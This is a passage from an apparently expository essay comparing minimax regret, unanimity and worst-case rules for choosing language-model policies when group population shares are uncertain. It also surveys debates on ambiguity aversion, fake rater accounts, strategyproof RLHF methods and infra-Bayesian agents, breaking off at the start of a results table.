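The standard objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose the developer finds a fourth response, Q, which A rates at 4 and B at 9. Its aggregate reward is 4.5 at w = 0.1, 5.5 at w = 0.3 and 6.5 at w = 0.5. Q's largest regret is 3.7, so it would not be chosen under minimax regret. But Q replaces Y as the best response at w = 0.5, which raises X's regret from 1.0 to 1.5. Y's largest regret is still 1.4, so the choice moves from X to Y. Adding Q would not change the choice under averaging or the worst-case rule.

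*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) shows that minimax regret still satisfies a weaker condition, under which adding an option can't change the ranking of the others unless it is strictly better than all of them in some possible state. Q matters because it is better than the other options if B makes up half the population. Adding gibberish or removing Z doesn't change the regrets of X and Y over the three shares. By contrast, scaling each group's rewards from 0 to 1 let gibberish change the choice even under averaging, so a developer who uses that scaling has little reason to reject minimax regret for being sensitive to added options.

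Minimax regret also has an advantage over the worst-case rule. The worst-case rule can reverse its ranking of two options when both are mixed with a third in the same proportions, as happened earlier with V, the mirror image of X. Under minimax regret, if every available policy is changed to give V half the time, every regret halves and the ranking stays the same. Puppe and Schlag's characterisation includes this independence condition. The worst-case rule, however, fully satisfies independence of irrelevant options.

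Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further by using failures of this independence to identify when a person perceives ambiguity. This fits the running example, where adding Q would never change the ranking of X and Y if the developer knew w. Ambiguity about w explains why the ranking can depend on Q, but a developer may still find it awkward that the choice depends on how thoroughly someone searched for alternatives.

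Puppe and Schlag also caution that regret still involves comparisons between states, even though it uses only differences within each one. Their characterisation requires the ranges of possible payoffs in different states to overlap. If the ranges don't overlap, a rule that ignores some states can satisfy the same conditions. The developer has to count a point of regret at w = 0.1 as much as a point at w = 0.5.

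### Training with regret

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, train a language model to limit regret across groups of raters that the method infers. Like MaxMin-RLHF, the method alternates between sorting raters and retraining a model for each group. But it trains policies instead of reward models, and it gives each rater a probability of belonging to each group instead of a single assignment. Next, the method trains one policy for everybody. The regret of group k is the difference between its average reward from its own policy, π_k, and from the shared policy, π:

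E over π_k of [τ · log(π_k(y) / π_ref(y))] − E over π of [τ · log(π_k(y) / π_ref(y))].

The logarithm is the reward that π_k implies, up to an unknown constant for each prompt, which cancels because it appears in both terms. The algorithm alternates between training the shared policy for a few batches and giving more weight to groups with high regret, much as *Group Robust Preference Optimization* did for groups with high losses.

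In one test, simulated raters answered opinion-survey questions the way people in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan had. In another, they chose phrases to match one of three artificial personalities. The table shows the largest regret of any inferred group.

| Method | Opinion survey | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One model trained on all comparisons | 3.18 | 4.14 |
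| Picking a group's policy at random | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Training to minimise regret nearly halved the largest regret in the survey test compared with a single model, but the improvement in the personality test was only about 17%. Chidambaram and colleagues did not compare this method with a maxmin objective, so the results don't show that regret is the better target.

The groups may be hard to identify. With only one comparison per rater, two equally large groups with exactly opposite preferences look like people with no preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an econometrics theorem showing that, under mild conditions, asking each person to choose among three options instead of two reveals the distribution of preferences. For two of the artificial personalities, which were exact opposites, the method predicted choices correctly 58% of the time with three options, compared with 52% and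 55% with two.

This algorithm measures regret against each group's own ideal policy, whereas the definition above uses the best single policy for the whole population. Both benchmarks give the same largest regret when any weights are possible, but they can differ if a developer adapts the algorithm to a limited plausible set, such as one where B's share lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Giving X to A and Z to B would earn 7.25 at w = 0.5. Measured against that ideal, the largest regrets are 2.25 for X, 1.85 for Y and 3.15 for Z, so the choice is Y instead of X. The stricter benchmark, which uses each group's ideal, makes sense if the system can tell the groups apart. If everybody has to get the same answer, it counts as regret the loss of a reward that no policy could achieve.

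Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use regret to guard against errors in the fitted reward. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. In their training method, this means that the true average rewards of the responses to a prompt may differ from the fitted ones by at most δ in total. If r̂(y) is the fitted reward, the largest regret of a policy is

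max over y of [r̂(y) + δ · (1 − π(y))] − E over π of [r̂(y)].

The adversary uses its whole budget to raise the reward of one response y by δ. The best policy for the new rewards would always give y and gain the full δ, whereas π gains only δ · π(y). The adversary therefore chooses a response with a high fitted reward that π rarely gives. Under the worst-case rule, the adversary instead lowers the reward of the policy's most common response, which pushes the policy to spread its probability evenly.

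At w = 0.3, the fitted rewards in the running example are 6.6 for X, 6.4 for Y and 5.5 for Z. With δ = 3, the worst-case rule chooses each response a third of the time. Minimising regret chooses X 48% of the time, Y 41% and Z 11%. Wang and colleagues prove that if the fitted reward ranks the responses correctly, the regret-minimising policy's true reward is at least as high as the worst-case policy's for the same δ.

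Training a model this way means adding a bonus to the rewards of sampled responses. The bonus is larger for responses that have a high fitted reward but that the policy seldom gives, and δ grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. In a test with a small model, the peak gain over the initial policy, measured with a separate reward model, was 1.43 for this method and 0.79 for the worst-case version.

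The method isn't designed for uncertain weights. As w moves from 0.3 to 0.5, the aggregate reward falls by 1.6 for X and 0.4 for Y and stays the same for Z, so δ would have to be at least 2 to cover the plausible set. But a δ of 2 also allows Z's reward to rise by 2 while the others stay the same, which no share for B could cause. When only the weights are uncertain, computing regret directly over the plausible set is better.

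### Ranking only what all plausible weights agree on

A more modest approach is to rank one policy above another only if the first has a higher aggregate reward at every plausible set of weights. Economists call this kind of ranking a Bewley preference, after Truman Bewley. In the running example, Y beats Z at all three shares, so the developer can discard Z. X and Y remain unranked because X is better at 0.1 and 0.3, but Y is better at 0.5.

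Adding a constant to a group's rewards can't affect this ranking, because it compares policies at the same weights. Rescaling a group's rewards can, but here the change would have to be large. Y beats Z at all three shares unless B's rewards need multiplying by 3 or more. With no information about the weights, however, one response beats another only if both groups agree. A and B disagree about every pair, so no response beats another.

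*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) studies how a society should combine the views of people who each have such an incomplete ranking. In its example, Ann and Bob compare a reform with a status quo that gives each of them 0. In one state of the world, the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both think that each state has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good, because each would expect to gain from the reform at some probabilities in that range. Yet the reform lowers their total utility by 40 in either state. So when people's interests conflict, the fact that they all hesitate is a poor reason for society to hesitate.

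Kurata and Nakamura's remedy is to respect shared hesitation only when people agree about how good the outcomes are and differ only in what they find plausible. This could apply to two advisers who accept the same rewards for A and B but disagree about B's share. Suppose one thinks it is between 0.1 and 0.2 and the other between 0.4 and 0.5. For any pair of shares, one from each adviser, the developer's plausible set must then contain at least one value from the range between them, endpoints included. A set containing only 0.1 would fail, because it leaves out the second adviser's view. A set containing only 0.3 would pass, although neither adviser finds 0.3 plausible, and it would settle the choice in favour of X.

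If the developer keeps all three shares, unanimity rules out Z but doesn't settle the choice among X, Y and the many possible mixtures of the two. The developer still has to release some model, and could keep the current one unless every plausible share favours a change. But the system would then keep giving whichever of X or Y it started with.

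## Is it rational to be averse to ambiguity?

Unanimity leaves the choice between X and Y open. The worst-case and smooth rules settle it by treating uncertainty about the weights as a reason for caution. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The ambiguity aversion literature* that this aversion to ambiguity, though common, is a mistake.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein take their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler. A choice is rational if the person who made it doesn't regret it after hearing an analysis of the decision, without learning any new facts. People who judge that two events happening together is more likely than one of them happening usually fail this test, because they see the error once someone explains it. The choices Ellsberg described can look sensible even after an explanation, as long as no news arrives between them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein therefore ask what people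 who make these choices would do if they received some news and had to choose again.

Dynamic consistency requires people to carry out the plan that looked best at the start. Consequentialism, in the economists' sense, requires them to ignore what would have happened in cases that new information has ruled out. Anyone who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule satisfies both. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to the critique, accepts that no theory can satisfy both principles and also allow every attitude to ambiguity, but sees nothing irrational in giving up one of the three.

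### Money already spent

The examples apply to a developer if the colour of the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn stands for the group of the next user. The group that black stands for makes up a third of users, and the groups that red and yellow stand for share the other two thirds in an unknown proportion. The developer earns 10 points if the system's answer suits the next user and nothing if it doesn't.

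The developer first decides whether to give up S points for a feature that suits yellow users. They then learn whether the next user is yellow. If not, they choose between an answer that suits black users and one that suits red users.

| Plan | Groups served | Lowest expected payoff | With S = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't pay, then serve black | Black | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Don't pay, then serve red | Red | 0 | 0 |
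| Pay, then serve black | Black and yellow | 3.33 − S | 0.33 |
| Pay, then serve red | Red and yellow | 6.67 − S | 3.67 |

At a cost of 3, the worst-case rule favours paying and then serving red users. At a cost above 10/3, it favours not paying and then serving black users. A developer who sticks to the best plan therefore serves red users after paying 3, but black users after declining to pay 3.5. Yet the developer faces the same second decision in both cases. The user is either black or red, the developer has the same information about which, and they can't recover the 3 points once paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that ignoring such sunk costs is one of the first things economics students learn.

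Siniscalchi replies that the cost is a distraction because it determines only whether the developer buys the feature. If the feature were free, the second choices of a developer who had it and one who didn't would differ in the same way. The choice depends on whether yellow users would have been served well. So the example shows a failure of consequentialism, which some theorists deliberately give up.

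But keeping to the plan requires odd beliefs. Under the economists Hanany and Klibanoff's method, the developer discards whichever probability distributions would make them abandon it. After paying 3, they discard every distribution in which red users make up less than a sixth of the population, so they put the chance that a user who isn't yellow is red between 1/3 and 2/3. If they hadn't paid, they would have put it between 0 and 2/3 after the same news.

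Siniscalchi considers this method coherent, because it is meant to let context affect beliefs, but finds it unattractive. In Siniscalchi's example, black users make up a third of the population and red users at most a third, and the developer learns that the user isn't yellow. The method can then leave a single distribution, and so no ambiguity, if a yellow user would have earned the developer a point, but it leaves the whole range of distributions if a yellow user would have earned nothing. Most economists think of ambiguity as a lack of information, yet the developer has the same information in both cases.

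### Changing one's mind

The developer could instead update every distribution by Bayes' rule and apply the worst-case rule again. Once they know that the user isn't yellow, the chance that the user is black is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance that the user is red is between 0 and 2/3. Serving black is then worth at least 3.33, while serving red may be worth nothing, so the developer serves black whether or not they paid for the feature. This satisfies consequentialism, but the developer abandons the plan to serve red.

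Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that a developer who doesn't foresee this change of mind can end up with an option that is worse in every state. Suppose a free policy serves black and yellow users. The developer can instead give up 0.1 points to serve yellow users and delay choosing between black and red until they know whether the user is yellow. They plan to serve red, which guarantees an expected payoff of 6.57, compared with 3.33 for the free policy. Then they learn that the user isn't yellow and switch to black. They end up serving black and yellow users, as the free policy would have, but with 0.1 points less. Siniscalchi agrees that choosing this way is irrational.

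Some ambiguity-averse people do abandon their plans when they learn more. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020), 157 subjects bet on a card drawn from a bag of 200. Sixty-six cards were red, and the rest were blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Half the cards of each colour had odd numbers and half had even. A subject could therefore bet on blue if the card was odd and yellow if it was even, which won with exactly 67 cards whatever the mixture. Of the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 22 chose a hedge of this kind. When they learned whether the card was odd or even, their hedge became a bet on one colour of unknown proportion, and 17 of the 22 switched to red.

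Among all the ambiguity-averse subjects, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Subjects didn't know beforehand that they would choose twice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have planned around their change of mind. The stakes were also tiny, because a bet on red was only half a percentage point less likely to win than the hedge.

### Paying not to know

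A developer who foresees the change of mind can avoid the dominated option, but may then refuse free information. Suppose the system serves yellow users in any case, and the developer can choose between black and red either now or after learning whether the next user is yellow. If they choose now, they serve red and guarantee 6.67 points. If they wait, they know they will switch to black, which guarantees only 3.33. They would therefore give up as much as 3.33 points to avoid the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially strange because the usual reason for being averse to ambiguity is a lack of reliable information.

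Siniscalchi answers that the two options differ in commitment as well as information. Choosing now commits the developer to serving red, and they would pay for that commitment. If the developer could commit to a plan for every possible piece of news, information could never make them worse off, just as under averaging.

The trade-off is clearer in a variation where, without the news, the developer can serve either black and yellow users or only red ones. They choose the first, which guarantees 3.33. If they get the news and can commit to a plan, they can serve yellow users when the user is yellow and red users otherwise, which guarantees 6.67. If they cannot commit, they will switch from red to black, which returns the guarantee to 3.33. The news therefore raises the guarantee by 3.33, but only if the developer can commit.

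Smokers who flush away their cigarettes also give something up to restrict their later choices, and few people call them irrational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison because people can't reason away a craving but can replace a way of handling uncertainty that works badly. Siniscalchi sees no useful difference. He argues that if people still prefer red beforehand and black afterwards when they have had time to reflect, a theorist who calls them irrational is only expressing a taste for dynamic consistency.

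This is a good defence of a private gambler. It is weaker for a developer, whose rule affects other people. Members of A have no reason to accept a worse answer just because the developer still likes the rule on reflection. But a developer can commit more easily than a gambler, for example by publishing in advance what it will do after each possible result.

The unwelcome news in the example is which group one user belongs to, not the groups' shares, which a census of the users would reveal. A census can't hurt a developer who goes by the worst case. In the running example, the lowest possible reward after a census would be 6.0, the same as Y guarantees without one. The developer would give up no reward either to avoid the census or to see it. This indifference is a weakness of the worst-case rule, since the same census is worth 0.33 points under averaging and about 0.24 under the exponential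 smooth rule with a = 1.

Smooth ambiguity aversion works well for news about the weights because it evaluates uncertainty about them by expected utility. If the developer updates the second-order distribution by Bayes' rule, surveys of B's share can't cause reversals or give the developer a reason to avoid learning their results. Problems arise when the news changes which users the developer is considering.

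### Beliefs that prevent reversals

Some theorists keep both principles by restricting the set of distributions. Epstein and Schneider's condition, called rectangularity, requires the set to include every distribution formed by taking the chance of each piece of news from one member of the set and the chances after that news from another.

The set in the example fails this test. One of its distributions has no red users, so a third of all users aren't yellow. Another has no yellow users, and a third of the users who aren't yellow are black. Multiplying these fractions makes black users 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the population, but the developer knows they make up a third.

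Adding all such combinations to the set would prevent reversals, but it would discard a reliable figure, because red users' share could then be anywhere from 1/9 to 1. Serving black and yellow would guarantee nothing, while serving red and yellow would guarantee 3.33, so the developer would no longer make Ellsberg's second choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't work only for convenient kinds of news.

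The condition is more natural when the evidence comes in stages. If one survey gives a range for the share of users in each country, and separate surveys give ranges for B's share within each country, the developer can combine any figure from the first with any figures from the others. The resulting set is rectangular with respect to learning a user's country. It stops being rectangular if the developer also has a reliable figure for B's share of all users, because that figure rules out some combinations.

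Hill (2013) argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* that the supposed conflict comes from a mistake about what people are planning for. Someone who chooses between black and red beforehand is planning for "not yellow" only if they expect to learn exactly whether the user is yellow. If they think they might instead learn nothing, or something else, their first choice has to serve several cases at once, so it needn't match what they would choose in any one of them. Hill proves that if the two principles apply to the cases people actually have in mind, people can satisfy both and still be averse to ambiguity.

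Hill also proves that if people do expect exactly this news, dynamic consistency makes their set of priors rectangular, so they can't make Ellsberg's choices. Deciding to collect information may therefore change their beliefs before any information arrives. On this view, they refuse information only if getting it would mean losing other information they had expected.

This defence is hard to apply to a developer who knows what the system's logs will record. If black users are a third of the population in every distribution in the set, the set is rectangular only if it leaves no doubt about the split between red and yellow users. Switching on a log doesn't settle that split, and it gives the developer no reason to doubt a reliable count of black users. Hill's argument does defend people with vaguer expectations about what they will learn, which may be most people.

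Another option keeps both principles but drops the assumption that a plan in several steps is worth the same as a single choice with the same final payoffs. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) lists it alongside using rectangular sets and giving up either principle. This option has little appeal for a developer, because users' rewards don't depend on how many steps it took to choose the policy.

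### One user or all of them

In the urn examples, yellow stops mattering once the developer learns that the ball isn't yellow. But a language model answers many people, so yellow users still matter after the developer learns that one user isn't yellow. If the system already serves yellow users well, serving red users too guarantees good answers for two thirds of the population, whatever the split. Otherwise, serving black users is the only way to guarantee good answers for anyone. The choice between red and black should therefore depend on whether the developer bought the feature for yellow users. The sunk-cost argument is much weaker here, because yellow users are a large group of real people rather than a possibility that a gambler could ignore.

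A single training run also works as a commitment because it fixes the answers for every kind of user in advance. The model doesn't reapply the worst-case rule to each prompt.

This protection can disappear when the developer collects more data and retrains. Suppose a census shows that B makes up exactly 0.3 of all users. Half the users are on phones and half on computers, but nobody knows how B's members divide between them. B's share of phone users could be anything from 0 to 0.6, and its share of computer users is 0.6 minus that. If the developer trains one model for everybody, the model gives X, with an aggregate reward of 6.6, because there is no ambiguity about B's overall share.

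The developer then starts recording each user's device and trains a separate policy for each device. On phones, the least favourable case is that B's share is 0.6. The aggregate reward there is 4.2 for X, 5.8 for Y and 5.5 for Z, so the worst-case rule picks Y. The same calculation picks Y on computers. Everybody now gets Y, and the aggregate reward over all users is 6.4 however B's members divide between devices. This is worse than the previous policy in every possible case, so the developer would have done better not to record the device. The smooth rule with a = 1 also switches to Y if B's share on phones is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6. A developer who trains a new model every six months makes the same switch if B's share is known for the year but not for each half.

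Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, explain such reversals by when an imaginary adversary chooses the probabilities. In their example, an outcome is "yes" with probability 2/3, and the decision maker sees a signal whose relation to the outcome is unknown. Before the signal appears, the best worst-case plan is to predict "yes" whatever the signal, which is wrong a third of the time. Once it has appeared, whatever it is, minimizing the worst-case error means tossing a coin, which is wrong half the time. The plan is right if the adversary had to choose before the signal appeared, and the coin toss is right if the adversary can choose afterwards.

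An adversary who chooses B's shares before seeing the device must make them average 0.3 across the two devices. One who chooses after seeing the device can set the share to 0.6 both times, which contradicts the census. The developer should imagine the first adversary, because B's share on phones doesn't depend on which device the developer is looking at. The developer should therefore choose the policies for both devices together, using a single objective that covers all users and allows only combinations of weights that could be true at once. Optimizing that objective again leads to X on both devices.

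Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that they do not comment on incomplete preferences, such as the unanimity ranking, or on minimax regret. They are right to exempt incomplete preferences. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) explains that Bewley's unanimity ranking stays dynamically consistent when each distribution is updated by Bayes' rule, but that using the worst case to choose between options it leaves unranked can reintroduce dynamic inconsistency.

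Minimax regret partly shares this problem. In the example with two devices, it recommends X for everybody if the developer considers all users together. If the developer applies it to each device separately and has to choose one response, it still recommends X. But if the developer can randomise, it recommends giving X only about 56% of the time and Y otherwise, which lowers the aggregate reward from 6.6 to about 6.5. This loss is smaller than under the worst-case rule, and the developer can avoid it in the same way, by considering all users together.

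Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, accepts the critique of ambiguity aversion but not the conclusion that people should always act on a single probability distribution. Nehring proposes that rational people should look for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity for its own sake. What counts as robust depends on the context, so they may legitimately violate the usual consistency requirements. Minimax regret is similar in that the appeal of X depends on what else the developer could have offered.

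### When somebody else sets the odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that ambiguity aversion, if it is a mistake, is common because people misapply a sensible habit. Outside the laboratory, people who offer a bet can often change the odds or know more about them than the people they offer it to. Someone selling a used car, for example, knows its faults. It makes sense to be wary of such offers, and people may carry that wariness over to an urn that nobody has rigged.

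Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which most subjects failed to treat a two-stage lottery with known odds like the equivalent one-stage lottery. Of the subjects who treated them alike, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the others were averse to it. They take this to mean that people who understand probability better are better at seeing when the habit of avoiding ambiguity doesn't apply. But the correlation could also mean that some people simply dislike uncertainty that comes in stages.

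Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that so many subjects, of different ages and in several countries, are misapplying a habit. He also notes that some experiments have tried to control for this. The board-of-nails experiment described earlier is evidence against the idea that subjects consciously suspect the experimenter, but it is weaker evidence against a habit, since habits can persist where they serve no purpose.

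Even if the habit explains Ellsberg's choices, a developer who gives up ambiguity aversion still needs a way to assign probabilities. In *Rejoinder*, their reply to their critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede that the Bayesian approach has no account of what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. They credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with drawing attention to this gap. Their critique therefore gives the developer a reason not to penalise ambiguity as such, but no help in deciding how likely it is that B's share is 0.5.

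The argument from manipulable odds also supports caution where somebody can manipulate them. Nobody sets B's share of a country's adults to make a language model perform badly, so the argument gives no reason to plan for the worst case over census error. But if anyone with an account can rate answers, an organised group can open many accounts and make itself look larger than it is. This is much harder in a panel where the developer draws the names at random and checks identities.

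Between these cases are companies that recruit raters for a fee. They may not want to distort the results, but they know more than the developer about who signed up, and they save money by recruiting whoever is easiest to reach. Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote the economist Richard Zeckhauser's advice to compare your knowledge with the other side's when the odds are hard for everyone to assess. A developer should therefore be more suspicious of a pool whose recruiter knows its flaws than of one that everyone knows equally little about.

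Suppose 30% of rater accounts appear to belong to B, and up to a fifth of all accounts may be fake. If a fifth are fake and all pose as members of A, B's share of the real raters is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. If they all pose as members of B, it is 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. If the real raters are representative of the target population, the plausible set runs from 0.125 to 0.375, and the worst-case rule picks Y. It would pick X if fewer than a tenth of the accounts could be fake.

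Before each round of training, an attacker can see how the current model behaves and then open new accounts. In Grünwald and Halpern's terms, this adversary moves after the signal, so the developer is right to consider the worst case again each round.

But real attackers usually want a particular answer, whereas the worst-case rule assumes an opponent who wants to minimize the aggregate reward. An attacker who wants the system to give X would pose as many members of A, so B's true share could be as high as 0.375, where Y is better by 0.25 points. An attacker who wants Y would pose as members of B, so B's true share could be as low as 0.125, where X is better by 1.25 points, and choosing Y out of caution would give the attacker what they wanted. A developer who has some idea of who is behind the fake accounts should use it to narrow the plausible set before taking the worst case.

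## What too much caution costs

If the plausible set is too wide, the worst-case rule guards against populations that can't exist, and the actual population gets worse answers as a result. The price of caution is the aggregate reward that a policy gives up at the mean weights, w̄:

price(π) = [max over π′ of R_w̄(π′)] − R_w̄(π).

In the running example B's mean share is 0.3, so X costs nothing, Y costs 0.2 and Z costs 1.1.

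Y is a worthwhile choice because it gives up only 0.2 points at the mean and raises the lowest aggregate reward over the three plausible shares from 5.0 to 6.0. Z gives up 1.1 points at the mean and raises the lowest reward only to 5.5, because it is worse than Y whenever B makes up less than three quarters of the population. A developer who stretches the plausible set to include a share of 0.8 will switch from Y to Z. The switch gains 0.1 points at 0.8, which the evidence rules out, and loses between 0.5 and 1.3 points at the three plausible shares.

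The calculated loss in aggregate reward from choosing Y is only as reliable as the estimate of B's mean share. If that mean were 0.4, Y would have the highest aggregate reward, so choosing it would lose nothing.

### When one small group decides

If every set of weights is plausible, the worst-case rule scores a policy by the reward of its worst-off group. Suppose 1% of users form a group, D, that rates Y at 4. The developer finds a new version of Y that A and B each rate one point higher, but D rates 0.1 lower. The average reward would rise by 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.99. The worst-case rule rejects the new version because the lowest reward falls from 4 to 3.9, even though the gain to A and B is ten times as large as D's loss and goes to 99 times as many people.

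Improvements that don't reach the worst-off group also don't raise the score under this rule. If A's reward for Z rose from 5.5 to 9, Z's score would stay at 5.5, because B's reward would still be 5.5. This wastes information in training, since MaxMin-RLHF uses only the group with the lowest reward at each step. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) objects similarly to choosing a classifier's settings by its accuracy on the worst group. The worst group in the validation data may not resemble the worst group when the classifier is used, so the paper proposes giving weight to several poorly served groups at once.

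### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Developers have only estimates of the groups' rewards. Suppose ten groups all have a true reward of 6 under some policy, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 5.2, because it is the one that random error lowered the most. With two groups the average would be 5.7, and with a hundred, 4.7.

This distorts the ranking of policies because it mostly lowers the scores of those that treat groups alike. Suppose a second policy gives one group 5.5 and the other nine 8. Its lowest estimate averages about 5.5, because errors rarely bring the other nine down that far. If the errors are independent, the worst-case rule will select this second policy about two times in three, although its true minimum is lower than the first's.

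Small groups have the noisiest estimates, so they are the most likely to look worst off by chance. If ten groups have the same true reward, but nine have a standard error of 0.2 and the tenth has one of 1.5, the tenth will have the lowest estimate about 42% of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues work out how many comparisons it takes, beyond those for ordinary RLHF, to find the worst-off group reliably. They measure the gap between groups by how evenly each group's ideal policy spreads its probability over responses. The number of extra comparisons grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest gap, so halving that gap multiplies the number by sixteen.

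### Exaggeration

If all weights are plausible, a group can also get the option it prefers by understating how much it values the others. With honest reports the rule picks Z, which A rates at 5.5. Suppose A's members instead rate Y at 0.5 and Z at 0. The lowest rewards become 1 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0 for Z, so the rule picks X. A gets its true reward of 9 and B gets 1. B could respond by rating X at −1, and the two groups could continue like this indefinitely.

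Groups can also manipulate an average by misstating their ratings, but a smaller group has to misstate them by more. With a share of 0.3, B can move the choice from X to Y by rating X at 0 instead of 1. A group with 1% of the weight would have to misstate its rating by 20 points to close the same gap of 0.2. When any weights are plausible, by contrast, the score changes by as much as the lowest-rating group changes its rating, however small that group is. Raters who only compare responses can't misstate a number, but they can make their preferences look stronger by being unnaturally consistent.

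In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a training method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. They show that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximises average welfare has this property. In their example for the second method, one dissenting rater destroys almost all the achievable welfare by claiming a strong preference for a feature that nobody cares about.

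Ruling out manipulation entirely can also greatly reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a classic voting theorem to show that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. In the worst case, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare with k raters, or 1% with 100 raters.

Partial protection against lying sacrifices less. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that lying can't help a rater who only wants to bring the median rating closer to their own. Suppose five raters give a response 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8. If the first one claims 0 instead of 2, the minimum falls from 2 to 0 and the mean from 5.4 to 5.0, but the median stays at 6. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea in a training method that uses the median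 of the raters' estimated tastes. Under further assumptions about the available policies, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater. But a median can ignore a minority entirely. If A makes up 70% of raters, the median rating of X is 9, however much B dislikes it.

Another option is to answer each question as a randomly drawn person would want. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is strategyproof if people's rewards are linear in a fixed list of features. In the running example, with B's share at 0.3, this method gives X 70% of the time and Z 30%, for an aggregate reward of 6.27 and a loss of 0.33. There is no general limit on how far the method can fall below the best average, but the loss was moderate in the four datasets the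 paper examined. The paper also shows that an ordinary pooled fit approaches a strategyproof vote as raters' choices become perfectly consistent. A pooled fit gives strong preferences a fixed vote, which was unfair to B but also limits what anyone can gain by exaggerating.

Two other proposals assume that groups will misreport. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size. It proves a limit on what a group can gain when all groups report strategically, in which case every group still names its true favourite. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) charges groups for their influence. In a simulated game with five groups, a group that misreported got a model it valued more but was worse off after paying.

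### Ignoring good news

Caution can also stop an agent from acting on what it learns. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Each hypothesis can contain many probability distributions, and the agent judges each action by the distribution under which it does worst. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built such an agent and tested it on two-armed gambling machines.

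In the first test, the agent knew only that one arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chose new probabilities at every step. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed a probability of at least 0.4, and would have kept pulling it no matter how often the first arm did better. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive. If there is no adversary, the agent can lose as much as 0.3 per pull forever.

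The second test measured how much reward this caution loses. One arm gave 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. A "safe" world had no other rewards or penalties, but in a "risky" world the better arm would occasionally lose 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent averaged over which arm was better but took the worst case over whether the world was safe. Regret in this test is the expected reward lost compared with someone who knew which arm was better and whether the world was safe.

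| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 0.4 |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 |

A regret of 39.6 means that in a typical safe world the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm about 99 times. It therefore collected almost no evidence that the better arm was safe. But relying on a badly wrong prior can lead to much larger losses than caution. Always choosing the worse arm in a safe world loses 40 points, while the unluckiest Bayesian runs in the risky world lost 960. Given those losses, playing safe is worthwhile if the chance of a risky world is above 4%.

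A developer can make the same mistake with population weights. Suppose everyone agrees on the target population, and repeated surveys put B's share near 0.1. If the developer keeps 0.5 in the plausible set, the worst-case rule still picks Y, which loses 1.4 points at the true share.

### Average, minimum and adaptive rewards

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, measured what is lost by training for the worst-off group. They trained three small language models to match how different groups answer survey questions. The groups were countries in one set of surveys and American demographic groups in the other. For each question, the model either gave a probability to every answer option or ranked the options by popularity. Each group's score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the result matched that group's answers.

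Srewa and colleagues compared three ways to combine the groups' scores into one reward: the average, the minimum, and an adaptive rule of their own. The adaptive rule has three steps:

1. Keep a running record h_g of each group's scores, made up of 80% of the old record and 20% of the latest score.
2. Give group g a weight proportional to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1), so that groups with poor records count for more.
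3. Return to a plain average once the groups' scores are nearly equal.

If two groups have records of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are about 0.27 and 0.73. This rule always gives every group some influence, unlike the minimum.

The table shows results for the ranking task. Each cell lists the mean score over groups, then the score of the worst-off group.

| Surveys and model | Trained on the average | Trained on the minimum | Adaptive |
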